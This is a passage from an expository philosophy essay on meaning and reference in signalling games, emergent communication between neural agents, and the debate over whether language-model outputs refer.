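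The other codes are more troubling for a referential theory. The scout has four labels and four messages, so there are 4! = 24 ways to give each label its own message. All 24 are stable and earn the full payoff. In eight of them, as in the tracking code, each part of the message goes with one feature. Chen calls the other sixteen cross-cutting. In the example above, the scout uses the high tone for plain 1 and striped 2, so the tone alone carries no information about the number or the stripes, yet the carrier never makes a mistake.

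Agents that learned by simple reinforcement did not favour the eight codes in which each part of a signal refers to a feature of the world. Chen found that, among the simulations that ended in one of the 24 codes, about a third ended in one of these eight, which matches their share of the total. Agents can therefore coordinate perfectly with signals whose parts do not each refer to a feature of the world, and in this game they usually do.

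The table shows that the scout in the cross-cutting code uses the high tone for exactly those labels that call for bay 1 when the notice is yellow, so the tone does have a meaning. The carrier could take it as the conditional order "if the notice is yellow, go to bay 1." In eight of the sixteen cross-cutting codes, one part of the message determines where to go if the notice is green, the other determines where to go if it is yellow, and neither part indicates whether the label is plain or striped. These codes are much easier to explain by what the carrier does with each part than by what each part stands for.

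A referentialist can answer that the high tone does stand for something, the property of being either plain 1 or striped 2. That property looks artificial only because the modeller listed numbers and stripes as the features, and Artiga's worry about who decides what the states are applies here too. In every code, the whole message still picks out one kind of label, so the content claim survives for complete signals. But Frege's explanation of how people understand new sentences needs parts that keep their referents in new combinations. If the warehouse introduced a plain label with a 3 on it and a new tone for 3, a carrier with the tracking code could combine that tone with the red light it already knew. A carrier with the cross-cutting code would have no tone for 1 or 2 to use as a model. The robots never have to extend their code in the original game, so they have no reason to prefer parts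 that refer.

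## Neural networks that learn their own signals, 2016 to 2026

In Chen's game, the scout could tell from the start whether a label was plain or striped. Since about 2016, researchers have had neural networks play similar games in which the networks must find their own distinctions in photographs or simulated worlds. The networks start with random settings and adjust them based on the rewards they receive. Researchers call the field emergent communication because the agents learn how to use their signals instead of following a designer's code.

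### Picking one picture out of two

The standard test is the referential game. A sender sees a target image and sends one or more symbols. A receiver sees the target among other images, in random order, and must pick it out. Both earn a reward if the receiver is right. This is Lewis's signalling game with photographs as the states. Like Steels's guessing game, it measures communication by whether the receiver identifies the target.

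*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) used photographs of 463 kinds of thing, such as cats, apples and cars, in 20 broader categories. In each round, a sender network and a receiver network saw the same two photographs, of different kinds of thing. The sender knew which one was the target and chose a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. An existing network, trained to classify photographs, first turned each image into a list of numbers, which the agents received as input. After training, the receiver in every pair identified the target in at least 99% of test games.

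To find out what the symbols stood for, Lazaridou and her colleagues grouped the kinds of thing by the symbol the sender used most often for each. They then measured purity, the share of kinds that belonged to the largest category in their group. The best sender used 58 of its 100 symbols and reached a purity of 46%, 27 points above chance. A simpler sender used only two symbols, whatever the size of its vocabulary, and still succeeded 99% of the time. Lazaridou and her colleagues thought these two symbols roughly separated living from non-living things.

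The sender could not reach a 99% success rate if its symbols simply meant "living" and "non-living". Suppose half the kinds are living. The symbol then helps only if one picture shows a living thing and the other doesn't, which happens half the time. Otherwise the receiver has to guess, so the success rate is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%. No other division into two classes does better. To reach 99%, the sender must compare the two pictures and use its symbols for something like "the darker one" and "the lighter one".

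In a second version of the game, the two agents saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, to stop them from relying on details of a particular photograph. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The agents still succeeded. For comparable senders with 100 symbols, the purity rose from 41% to 45%, but its margin over chance fell from 23 points to 21, so this is weak evidence that the symbols had become names for kinds.

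The symbols became much easier for people to interpret when the sender alternated between playing the game and learning the ordinary names of objects. People who saw the sender's word and a pair of new pictures then picked the right picture 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Few of the pictures showed anything the sender had a name for, so it had to use the names it knew for related things. For example, it sent "dolphin" for a picture of the sea, and all ten people who saw that pair picked the right one.

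### Success with pictures of nothing

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both versions of the game and trained 100 pairs of agents on each. They then replaced the images with random numbers, which depict nothing at all. The agents carried on almost as if nothing had happened. These are the success rates of the best pair from each version, where guessing would give 50%:

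| Training game | Test: same photographs | Test: different photographs | Test: random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

A symbol that means "dog" should not help an agent tell one patch of noise from another. Bouchacourt and Baroni took 1,000 pairs of noise inputs and switched which input in each pair was the target. The sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs, which suggests that the sender compared the two inputs instead of classifying the target.

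They also measured how far the agents agreed about which images were alike, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In successful pairs trained with the same photographs, the sender and receiver scored 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the image descriptions they had received. Two pictures of avocados had similar descriptions, but the sender treated them as dissimilar, and it treated a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly identical. So the agents shared a way of sorting images that had little to do with what the images showed.

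A referentialist can still argue that the symbol may stand for a relation, such as having more of some visual feature than the other input. Noise can differ in this way just as photographs can. That reading preserves the content claim, and the agents' close agreement fits the communication claim. But Harnad's complaint about the colour games applies here too, since the symbol only picks out one of two things that are both in view.

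The noise result shows that the agents could succeed without symbols that carried information about kinds of object, though it doesn't prove that their symbols carried none. The 83% success rate with different photographs must have come from something that pictures of the same kind have in common, but this may have been only a background feature, such as the green grass behind cows. This second game was also hard to learn, and only 19 of the 100 pairs reached 80% success. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) adds that such models usually get their image descriptions from a fixed network, so they show how symbols relate to those descriptions, not how the agents themselves see.

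### Two ways to translate a message

The receiver in a referential game only has to point. Other agents have to do something with what they learn, such as two simulated cars that must cross the same junction without being able to see each other. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, trained networks to do this by exchanging lists of numbers, and called the resulting code "neuralese". They wanted a dictionary between neuralese and English. As nobody speaks both languages, they first had to decide when two messages mean the same. They considered two definitions:

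- belief: a message means the probabilities it gives a listener for what the speaker may be observing, p(xₐ | z, x_b)
- behaviour: a message means the probabilities of the listener's possible actions after receiving it, p(u_b | z, x_b)

Here z is the message, xₐ and x_b are what the speaker and the listener observe, and u_b is the listener's action. The first definition is close to Skyrms's notion of information about states, except that it depends on what the listener already observes. The second is close to his notion of information about acts.

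The two definitions can give conflicting translations. Suppose a speaker sees one of three equally likely shapes, and the listener must pull the lever that matches its size:

| Shape | Word in language 1 | Word in language 2 | Right lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| few sides | its own name | "few" | large |
| hexagon | "hexagon" | "many" | large |
| another shape with many sides | its own name | "many" | small |

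A translator who wants to preserve belief should translate "hexagon" as "many", because the listener then gives the hexagon a probability of ½, whereas "few" would rule it out. But a listener who hears "many" can't tell which lever to pull, and "few" would make them certain to pull the right one. To get the right behaviour, the translator therefore has to say "few", even though it misdescribes the shape.

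Andreas and colleagues chose the definition of translation based on belief. They wanted people to understand how a learned system works as well as cooperate with it, and a translation optimised for behaviour can mislead them. This is a sensible reason, especially for someone who has to supervise the machines, but it concerns the purpose of translation. It gives the referentialist no evidence that the cars' messages are reports, and someone who wanted only correct behaviour could just as sensibly choose the definition based on behaviour.

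They also proved that preserving belief limits the harm to behaviour. The limit depends on D, which measures how far the translated message's probabilities diverge from the original's. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the listener always chooses the best action given its beliefs, translation reduces the reward by at most √(2D). With D = 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1. In the example that separates the two definitions, where "hexagon" becomes "many", D is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the limit is about 1.18. The theorem guarantees nothing in this case, because the limit is larger than the whole reward.

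In the driving game, a simulated human listener had to decide which of two situations a robot had been in when it sent a message. The listener was right 57% of the time with belief-based translations and 45% with a more conventional method, which picks the phrase people use most often in the same situations. In a second test, a robot drove alongside a replay of a real person's moves and messages. The pair completed the task 67% of the time with either method and 64% with random translations. The messages therefore seem to have made little difference to whether the cars got across, perhaps because a replayed human can't react.

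### Messages that nobody uses

Communication requires more than a link between an agent's messages and its situation, because the other agent may be ignoring the messages. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) therefore distinguish "positive signalling" from "positive listening". An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if some message it receives changes what it does. They found that most measures in use at the time tested only for positive signalling.

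Their experiment shows how one of the two can occur without the other. In each round of a game, two agents each choose one of two actions, and the pair of choices determines their payoffs. Both agents see all the payoffs, which change at random every round, and their interests only partly coincide. They exchange messages and then act at the same time. After training, one agent's messages clearly indicated what it was about to do. A researcher who looked only at these messages might have concluded that the agent was announcing its plans.

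Lowe and colleagues then trained agents whose messages never arrived, because a random symbol replaced each one on the way. The link between what an agent sent and what it did next, measured as mutual information, was just as strong:

| Training | Link between message and sender's next action |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 |
| Random symbol replaces every message | 0.20 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 |
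| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 |

The last two rows explain the result. The same internal layers fed the action and message outputs. In learning to act, these layers sorted situations by the best action, so even an untrained message output varied with that action. An observer could therefore learn something about what an agent would do from its messages, although no agent used them to decide how to act.

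To test whether agents were listening, Lowe and colleagues changed the message and kept the rest of the round the same. This had almost no effect on the other agent's action in 89% of games, and in 99.9% of games in a version with eight actions. The agents lost little by not listening, because they could already predict each other's choices about as well from the payoffs.

The test needs to change the message within a single situation. If the robots from the lifting example have as many beams to carry as crates to lift, B responds to "left" by going left half the time and right half the time. Averaged over all the jobs, the message carries no information about where B will go, even though B relies on it every time. Lowe and colleagues use a similar case to criticise an earlier measure that compared messages with the receiver's actions across all rounds.

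*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, explains why the question of whether agents use their messages had seldom come up before. Success in a referential game trivially depends on having a code, whereas in richer tasks agents may do well without using their messages. The test for positive listening is still easy to pass. A robot that brakes whenever it receives any message would pass, as would one that reacts to a single message and ignores the rest. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand and adds a version that takes the listener's sensitivity into account.

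The scrambled messages are a problem for anyone who equates meaning with information. On Skyrms's measure they have informational content about the sender's next action, but on the account of Shea and his colleagues they have no functional content, because they play no part in keeping the practice going. A referentialist can reply that the messages were natural signs, like smoke, and that only something with a user can refer. But then a symbol's referent depends on somebody using it, as use theorists have said.

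### Offers and talk

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, gave agents a task in which they might have reason to be dishonest. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each knows what the items are worth to itself but not to the other. They take turns, up to a limit of between four and ten moves, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they reach the limit without agreeing, neither gets anything.

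The agents could have two channels. One carried proposals, which bound the sender if the other agent accepted. The other carried strings of arbitrary symbols that bound neither agent, which game theorists call cheap talk. When the proposal channel was closed, an agent had to accept or reject the other's proposal without seeing it. In some pairs the agents were selfish, and in others both received the sum of the two rewards. The researchers scored the results as a share of the highest possible joint reward.

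Cheap talk did not help selfish agents, which mostly repeated a single symbol. They achieved 75% with it, 77% with no communication, and 87% with both cheap talk and proposals. Pairs that shared their rewards did best with cheap talk alone, achieving 99%, compared with 95% with no communication and 93% with proposals.

In one game, two agents that shared their rewards divided four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued each pepper at 1 point, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 9, while agent B valued them at 7, 0 and 10. A first proposed to take the cherries and the strawberry, for a joint reward of 72. After B sent six symbols, A gave up the strawberry, which was worth one point more to B, and the joint reward rose to the maximum of 73.

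The researchers also trained a separate network to predict the agents' private values from their messages. It predicted 81% of B's values correctly when the agents shared rewards and 25% when they were selfish, compared with 20% by chance. Its accuracy on A's values was close to chance in both cases. So in the cooperative pairs, B told A how much it valued the items, and A worked out the division.

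A referential theory can explain that result, because B's messages carry information about B's values and A uses it. The selfish pairs don't count against the theory either, since they had things to refer to but no reason to be informative. But reference doesn't explain why the same agents did better with proposals. Cao and colleagues emphasise that proposals are binding, which fits Singh's view that a message's meaning lies in the commitment it creates. However, proposals also had a fixed meaning from the start, while the agents had to invent one for the symbols. Separating the two explanations would require proposals that an agent could withdraw after the other had accepted them.

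The conclusion that language requires cooperation is also stronger than the experiment supports. The agents had no memory of earlier games, so lying could not damage an agent's reputation. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated games would make cheap talk more trustworthy.

### Perfect coordination with opposite codes

*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers' common assumption that agents who coordinate reliably must understand each other. It uses a game between two agents in separate rooms. The sender sees either red or green and sends a signal. The receiver then opens or closes a switch. Both receive 1 if the action was right for the colour and −1 if it was wrong. The sender never sees the action, the receiver never sees the colour, and neither knows which action goes with which colour. The agents are simpler than neural networks. Each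 keeps a table of the total reward it has earned from using each signal with each colour as sender and with each action as receiver.

Pairs of agents took turns as sender and receiver for 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The pairs always ended up coordinating perfectly. The researchers then tested what each sender would have done if it had received its own signal. In 49% of rounds it would have taken the same action as the actual receiver, and in the rest it would have taken the opposite one. In about 40% of the pairs, the sender's action would never have matched the receiver's, even though the agents had learned to coordinate perfectly.

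It is easy to see how this can happen. Suppose the right actions are to open the switch for red and close it for green, and that the agents have learned these rules:

| Signal | A sends it for | B responds by | B sends it for | A responds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | red | opening | green | closing |
| y | green | closing | red | opening |

Every message gets the right response, but the code from A to B is the reverse of the code from B to A, and nothing in the game connects the two. When A sees red, it sends x and B opens the switch, whereas A would close the switch if it received x.

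The trouble starts when the group changes. These are the average rewards before and after another 10,000 rounds with new partners:

| Group | Reward | Sender would have acted alike | Change | Later reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 49% | a third agent joins | 0.80 |
| Three agents, all pairs play | 0.99 | 98% | a fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
| Three agents, two of which never play each other | 0.99 | 50% | those two start to play | 0.71 |

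A newcomer who plays with both A and B hears x for red from one and x for green from the other. Because it can't tell who is sending, it can't respond correctly to both. If three agents all play one another from the start, each listens to the other two, so those two must send the same code. This applies to every pair, so all three end up with one code.

Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that a shared interpretation requires at least three agents, and that every agent must be able to play with every other. The second condition seems stricter than necessary. Suppose five agents form a ring and each plays only with its two neighbours. If they use two signals and never fail, agents 1 and 3 must share a code because agent 2 listens to both. By the same reasoning, 3 agrees with 5, 5 with 2, and 2 with 4. All five therefore use the same code, although half of the pairs have never played together.

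Mismatched pairs also fail to recover partly because of how the agents learn. They add up rewards without discounting old ones, and they stop experimenting after 5,000 rounds. By the time the third agent arrives, each of the original two has built up roughly 2,000 points for its usual signal for each colour. In the next 10,000 rounds, it sees each colour as sender only about 1,700 times, so even if it failed every time, it would still prefer its usual signal. Agents that gave more weight to recent results might well recover.

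The experiment is a clear counterexample to the simplest form of the communication claim, because the paired agents succeed without giving a signal the same interpretation. A referentialist can reply that the agents do share referents within each direction of communication. When A sends x to B, x refers to red, and B responds accordingly. When B sends x to A, x refers to green. On this view, each direction is an ordinary Lewis signalling system, so the pair has two languages that happen to use the same signals, and it is misleading to say that the agents misunderstand each other.

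This is a good reply, but it changes what shared reference is supposed to explain. Two agents can coordinate without a single code for everyone, but they need one to coordinate with a third agent or to learn from each other about the world. If A assumes that B reads x as A does, A will wrongly conclude from its rewards that closing the switch is right when the light is red. An engineer who wants robots from different teams to work together should therefore test them with new partners, since robots can coordinate perfectly with their old partners without sharing a code.

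### Sending plans

The title of a second 2025 paper, *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh), suggests a direct comparison between messages about the world and messages about what an agent intends to do. The experiments put two agents on a grid with two goals, and the agents succeed when each occupies a different goal. The pair earns 1 for success, loses 0.1 if both occupy the same goal, and loses 0.01 with every step. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. In the main experiments, an agent can see only objects within two cells of itself.

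One pair of agents could send a single bit per step and had to invent a use for it. In another pair, each agent first simulated its own next three moves, using its current policy and a learned model of how its situation would change. A further network then condensed the simulation into eight symbols, each with eight possible values. A third pair could send nothing. Their success rates were:

| Messages | 10 × 10 grid | 15 × 15 grid |
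|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One bit, use left to the agents | 30.8% | 12.2% |
| Eight symbols from a simulated plan | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The difference is very large, but it doesn't show that plans make better messages than observations, because none of the agents were designed to send observations. The comparison also changes several things at once, including how much information a message can carry. Eight symbols with eight possible values each carry up to 24 bits, against one bit for the rival method. On a 10 × 10 grid, seven bits are enough to specify a goal's exact position, which would be very useful to a partner that can see only two cells ahead.

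It is also uncertain whether the eight symbols describe plans. The simulation starts from a summary of what the agent has just observed, and the message could simply encode that summary. Hill and colleagues train the whole system on the task's reward and describe no separate penalty for predicting the future wrongly. The symbols could therefore mostly describe where the goals are. One test would be whether the messages predict the sender's next moves better than they predict what it has seen.

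The score of zero without messages is also suspicious. Two agents moving at random on the smaller grid would have a 2/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 5,000, chance of being on different goals at any given step. Over 200 steps, they would succeed in roughly 3 or 4% of episodes. Agents that never succeed have probably learned something worse than random movement, such as standing still. So the zero reflects a failure of training and doesn't measure what agents can do without communication.

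Hill and colleagues tested whether the single bit had any effect. On a 6 × 6 grid where both agents could see everything, replacing every message with a constant lowered the success rate only from 89.4% to 88.6%. When the agents could see only three cells ahead, the same change lowered it from 31.9% to 30.3%. They report no such test for the plan messages. Bandwidth alone doesn't explain the gap between the two methods, because the agents failed to learn the task when the unstructured channel had more than one symbol or more than three values. The simulated plan evidently made a large message easier to learn, whatever the message was about.

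Even if the symbols describe plans, a referentialist can treat them as reports about the sender, like "left" in the lifting example. Such reports help only if the sender sticks to its plan. In this experiment, the same policy generates the simulated and real moves, so the reports are fairly reliable by design.

### Whether the field reduces meaning to a mapping

Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, argue that most of this research rests on a narrow idea of meaning. They reviewed 13 models that they considered representative, from Lewis's game to mobile robots, and made three criticisms. Researchers give the agents ready-made symbols, so the models don't explain where symbols come from. The messages mostly describe the world and seldom direct or coordinate action. And researchers treat meaning as a mapping from discrete signals to discrete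 referents.

They blame the influence of information theory and, in part, Skyrms. Lewis's *Convention* contains the word "coordination" 138 times and "information" 11 times, while Skyrms's 2010 book on signals contains them 7 and 358 times, respectively.

A model can escape the complaint about description and still face the complaint about mapping. Zubek and colleagues describe a 2018 model by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel in which agents tell one another what to do, for example to go to the blue landmark. The agents developed messages with a verb and a noun. They sent the verb first, so that the receiver could move to a central position before it knew which landmark to head for. These messages work as orders, but each symbol still maps neatly onto a type of action or a landmark, as a referentialist who separates content from force would expect.

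The exception reviewers cite most often is a 2016 model by Grouchy and colleagues, in which simulated robots that cannot see one another produce offspring when they meet. The robots emit continuous signals, and some populations evolved a kind of dialogue in which each robot's signal depended on the other's. It is hard to assign a referent to such a signal, and the robots coordinated without one. But most populations evolved signals that corresponded to the robot's position along one axis, and the dialogue evolved from this simpler code, so coordination without a fixed mapping seems to have depended on an earlier mapping between signals and positions.

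The charge about mapping is fair for referential games. It fits the driving, negotiation and matrix games less well, because researchers there studied how messages affected the receiver, and the 2020 survey had already listed measures of both sending and listening. The reviewers picked their 13 models as examples, so their list can't show what most of the field does. Recording a mapping also doesn't commit a researcher to a theory of meaning, and the same reply applies to the similar accusation by Grim and his colleagues.

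The approach is still in use. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) define the semantics of a language as a function from messages to meanings. Their method looks for this function in messages about images. It collects the messages for all images that share a property, such as containing a circle, and finds the positions where those messages always have the same symbol. It discards any position that is constant across all images and reports the rest as rules that link symbols to properties. This procedure is reasonable for a referential game, because the listener only chooses an image.

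Such a method could miss a rule in Chen's warehouse game. In the tracking code, the messages for labels with a 1 are "red, high" and "blue, high", so the method would find that a high tone means 1. In the cross-cutting code, the same labels get "red, high" and "blue, low", which have nothing in common, so the method would find no rule for the number. Vanderplaetse and colleagues do allow for more abstract properties, which they call hyperattributes, so a researcher who thought to list "plain 1 or striped 2" would find the rule for the tone.

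## Whether the words of language models refer, and what follows for agents built on them

The networks in the last section had to invent their signals, but a language model learns words that people already use. It is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of human writing to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Chatbots and many software agents now run on such models. People use the word "bear" for a kind of animal, and philosophers disagree about whether the word still refers to that animal when a language model produces it.

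### An octopus on the cable

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known sceptical argument. They took meaning to be a relation between linguistic form, such as marks or sounds, and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. On their view, a system trained only on form has no way to learn that relation.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, retell the story Bender and Koller used. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to impersonate one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing, but it fails when the other islander asks for help against a bear, because it has never had access to the things the words are about.

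The bear example doesn't settle whether a model's words refer. Someone who knows what a bear is may have no idea how to fight one off, so a useless answer doesn't show that the word fails to refer. A useful answer wouldn't show that it does refer, either. Today's chatbots readily give advice about bears, which they can draw from the many texts on the subject, and a sceptic can say that this is still only form. Researchers in language processing were already divided before ChatGPT. In a 2022 survey cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

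### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend a stronger conclusion with a short argument:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has the right kind of intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have them.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

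Hattiangadi and Schoubye start the case for the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. If that is right, her intention determined what "bat" stood for, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently. Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them, which makes four readings.

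These cases show only that a speaker's intention determines which of a word's existing meanings applies. To cover every word, Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. "Boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean the luggage space of a car. A speaker has to adopt one set of conventions, and they think this takes an intention too. The intention can be implicit. Sita doesn't have to think about conventions, as long as she has a concept that corresponds to the word and a thought containing that concept explains her utterance.

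One of their own examples weakens the premise. They accept that if Sita overhears the sentence about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, her report means whatever the first speaker meant. Someone else's intention can therefore determine what a speaker's words mean. They think such cases are rare among people, but a defender of language models could say that for a model they are the normal case.

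For the second premise, they give several reasons:

- Software cuts the text into tokens by how often strings of letters occur, not by what they mean, and "bat" gets the same code for the animal as for the cricket bat.
- The same kind of network can train on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it registers that its data are language.
- Training rewards the prediction of tokens, so any implicit beliefs the model has would be about which tokens go together.
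- Sita answers a question about the way to New York University by remembering facts about the subway. A model calculates which tokens are likely to come next and picks one partly at random, so it can give contradictory answers to the same question.

The claim about codes is true only of the input. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) explains that current models recalculate the vector (the list of numbers) for each word from the words around it. "Play" gets one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play", and the two kinds of bat can get different vectors too. The point about proteins concerns a type of network, so it doesn't show what a particular network lacks after training on English. Similarly, nerve cells can serve sight or hearing, but this doesn't show that a brain can't tell sight from hearing.

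Hattiangadi and Schoubye also define implicit intentions as connections from internal representations to behaviour, so their second premise is partly empirical. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku writing rhyming couplets. Features for possible rhyme words became active before the model began the second line, and that line changed when the researchers suppressed the planned word or inserted another. A plan to end a line with a certain word is an internal state that explains later output, but it need not involve the thing the word stands for, so the study doesn't refute the premise.

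Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs can be useful even if they are meaningless, because readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and reads that a bat can, will take "bat" to mean the animal because only that reading makes the answer relevant. This is a reasonable account of how people read chatbots, but it is harder to apply when one model acts on a message that another wrote, because there may be nobody to do the pretending.

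### Meaning without reference

In 2022, the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied to Bender and Koller that meaning may not require reference. On their view, called conceptual role semantics, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. People cannot directly perceive justice, prime numbers or quarks, and they learn much of what they know about them from how the words relate to other words. A model can learn such relations from text. Accepting this reply means giving up the content claim, that a word's content is its referent.

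An experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, which van Duijn and colleagues summarise, shows how much a model can do with such relations. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north" in a small grid world written out as text, and it then handled direction words that were not in the examples. It could also do this when they rotated the whole world, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction.

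GPT-3 had evidently learned how the direction words relate to one another. But it also coped with the rotated world, so those relations can't have been enough to identify north, and it needed the examples for that. A referentialist would expect this, because the relations between words narrow down what they could stand for, and something else has to fix the rest.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that Piantadosi and Hill conflate the question of whether a model's representations are systematically related, which they clearly are, with the question of whether those relations amount to meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) doubts that conceptual role semantics fits language models, because the theory relies on non-linguistic representations that people have before they learn the words. It accepts, though, that models can develop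 internal representations that track aspects of the world.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to the theory even for the word "and", where it looks strongest. Someone who means conjunction by "and" will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and each of them from "A and B". A model's outputs may follow this pattern, but so does an electrical gate that switches on only when both its inputs are on, and the gate doesn't mean "and". The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B are propositions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's outputs never express propositions. So this objection depends on their main argument and adds little to it.

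### Reference borrowed from a community

Other replies accept that words refer but deny that a speaker needs contact with the referent. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways of producing the false sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants happen to trace it in sand and have said nothing. In the other, Luke sends it as a text message, having read a single mistaken sentence about Peano and knowing nothing else about him. Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his one substantive belief about him fits Gödel instead. Following Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word "Peano" refers through the history of its use in his community.

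The text that goes into a language model has the same kind of history. So it is misleading to say that the model receives only form, since the forms have referents whether or not the model has any access to them. This is compatible with some of what Bender and Koller said, because they asked whether a model can learn the relation between words and things, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether its words stand in that relation. Mandelkern and Linzen think the answer depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community, and they leave that open.

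Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the story about Luke but think it leaves out Kripke's requirement that each new speaker intend to use a name as the previous one did. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection. They reply that the intention must be very undemanding, because small children refer successfully without any clear idea of a linguistic community, and they warn against holding models to a higher standard. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a model can have a minimal intention to follow established usage.

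A theory of reference can drop the intention altogether. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that reference depends on external relations and not at all on a system's internal computations. They suggest that a system can refer to whatever is the main causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has read under that name, then on this theory a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score has referred to the boxer. The objection works against a theory that gives each name one source. A theory that lets the conversation select the source could avoid it, but would then need to account for what the model does with the conversation.

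Another of their arguments is less of a threat to externalists, who think that reference depends on facts outside the speaker. If people spoke a language with the same sentences as English, in the same proportions, but with quite different meanings, training on it would produce the same model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this against the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald, who think that a model's text has a derived meaning, much as a photocopy does, because the model is causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible. But externalists accept a similar case, in which Putnam's two speakers have exactly the same thoughts but refer to different liquids, so the argument causes trouble only for someone who wants meaning to make a difference inside the model.

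Language models now write some of the text from which later speakers learn words. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that philosophers have mostly asked whether models get meaning from the community, and seldom how models' outputs change the community's usage. If reference passes along a chain of speakers, whether a model can be a link in that chain begins to matter to people too.

### States that training selected

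In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière revive Harnad's question for systems that work with vectors instead of symbols. They argue that a model's internal states can represent the world under two conditions:

- The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect chain.
- Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information.

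Text can satisfy the condition about information because it was written by people who perceive the world and act in it. For the condition about selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If developers reward accurate answers, success depends on how the world is, and an internal state that helps produce true answers survives because of what it tracks. Images or a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that only translates commands for a robot's motors gains no new ability to refer just because the robot moves.

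Van Duijn and colleagues suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in a narrow domain such as a board game. The best evidence comes from a small network trained only on lists of Othello moves. Researchers could read the board position from the network's internal states, and when they edited those states to flip a piece, the network predicted moves that were legal in the edited position. But good predictions don't guarantee a coherent map. Van Duijn and colleagues also describe models trained on Manhattan taxi rides that predicted the next turn almost perfectly. The street map that researchers reconstructed from those predictions was full of impossible streets, and the models' performance collapsed when the rides included unusual detours.

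The appeal to fine-tuning has drawn more objections. Schüle thinks that fine-tuning mostly controls a model's output and hardly changes its internal representations, since earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities without it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a model's states before fine-tuning represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe, not the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of grounding matters but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

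The force of the objection about human beliefs depends on who or what does the grading. Suppose people grade a model's answers to 1,000 questions and are mistaken about 50 of them. A state that tracked the truth would earn the reward 950 times, while a state that tracked the graders' opinions would earn it every time, so training would favour the second. But if a program checks whether a file is in the right folder after the model has tried to move it, no one's opinion about the file affects the reward. Agents that train on the results of their own actions may therefore meet the condition about selection more clearly than chatbots do. Van Duijn and colleagues add that such feedback reaches a model's weights only if developers use the records of its actions for further training, and is otherwise just more text for the model to read.

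### Referential profiles

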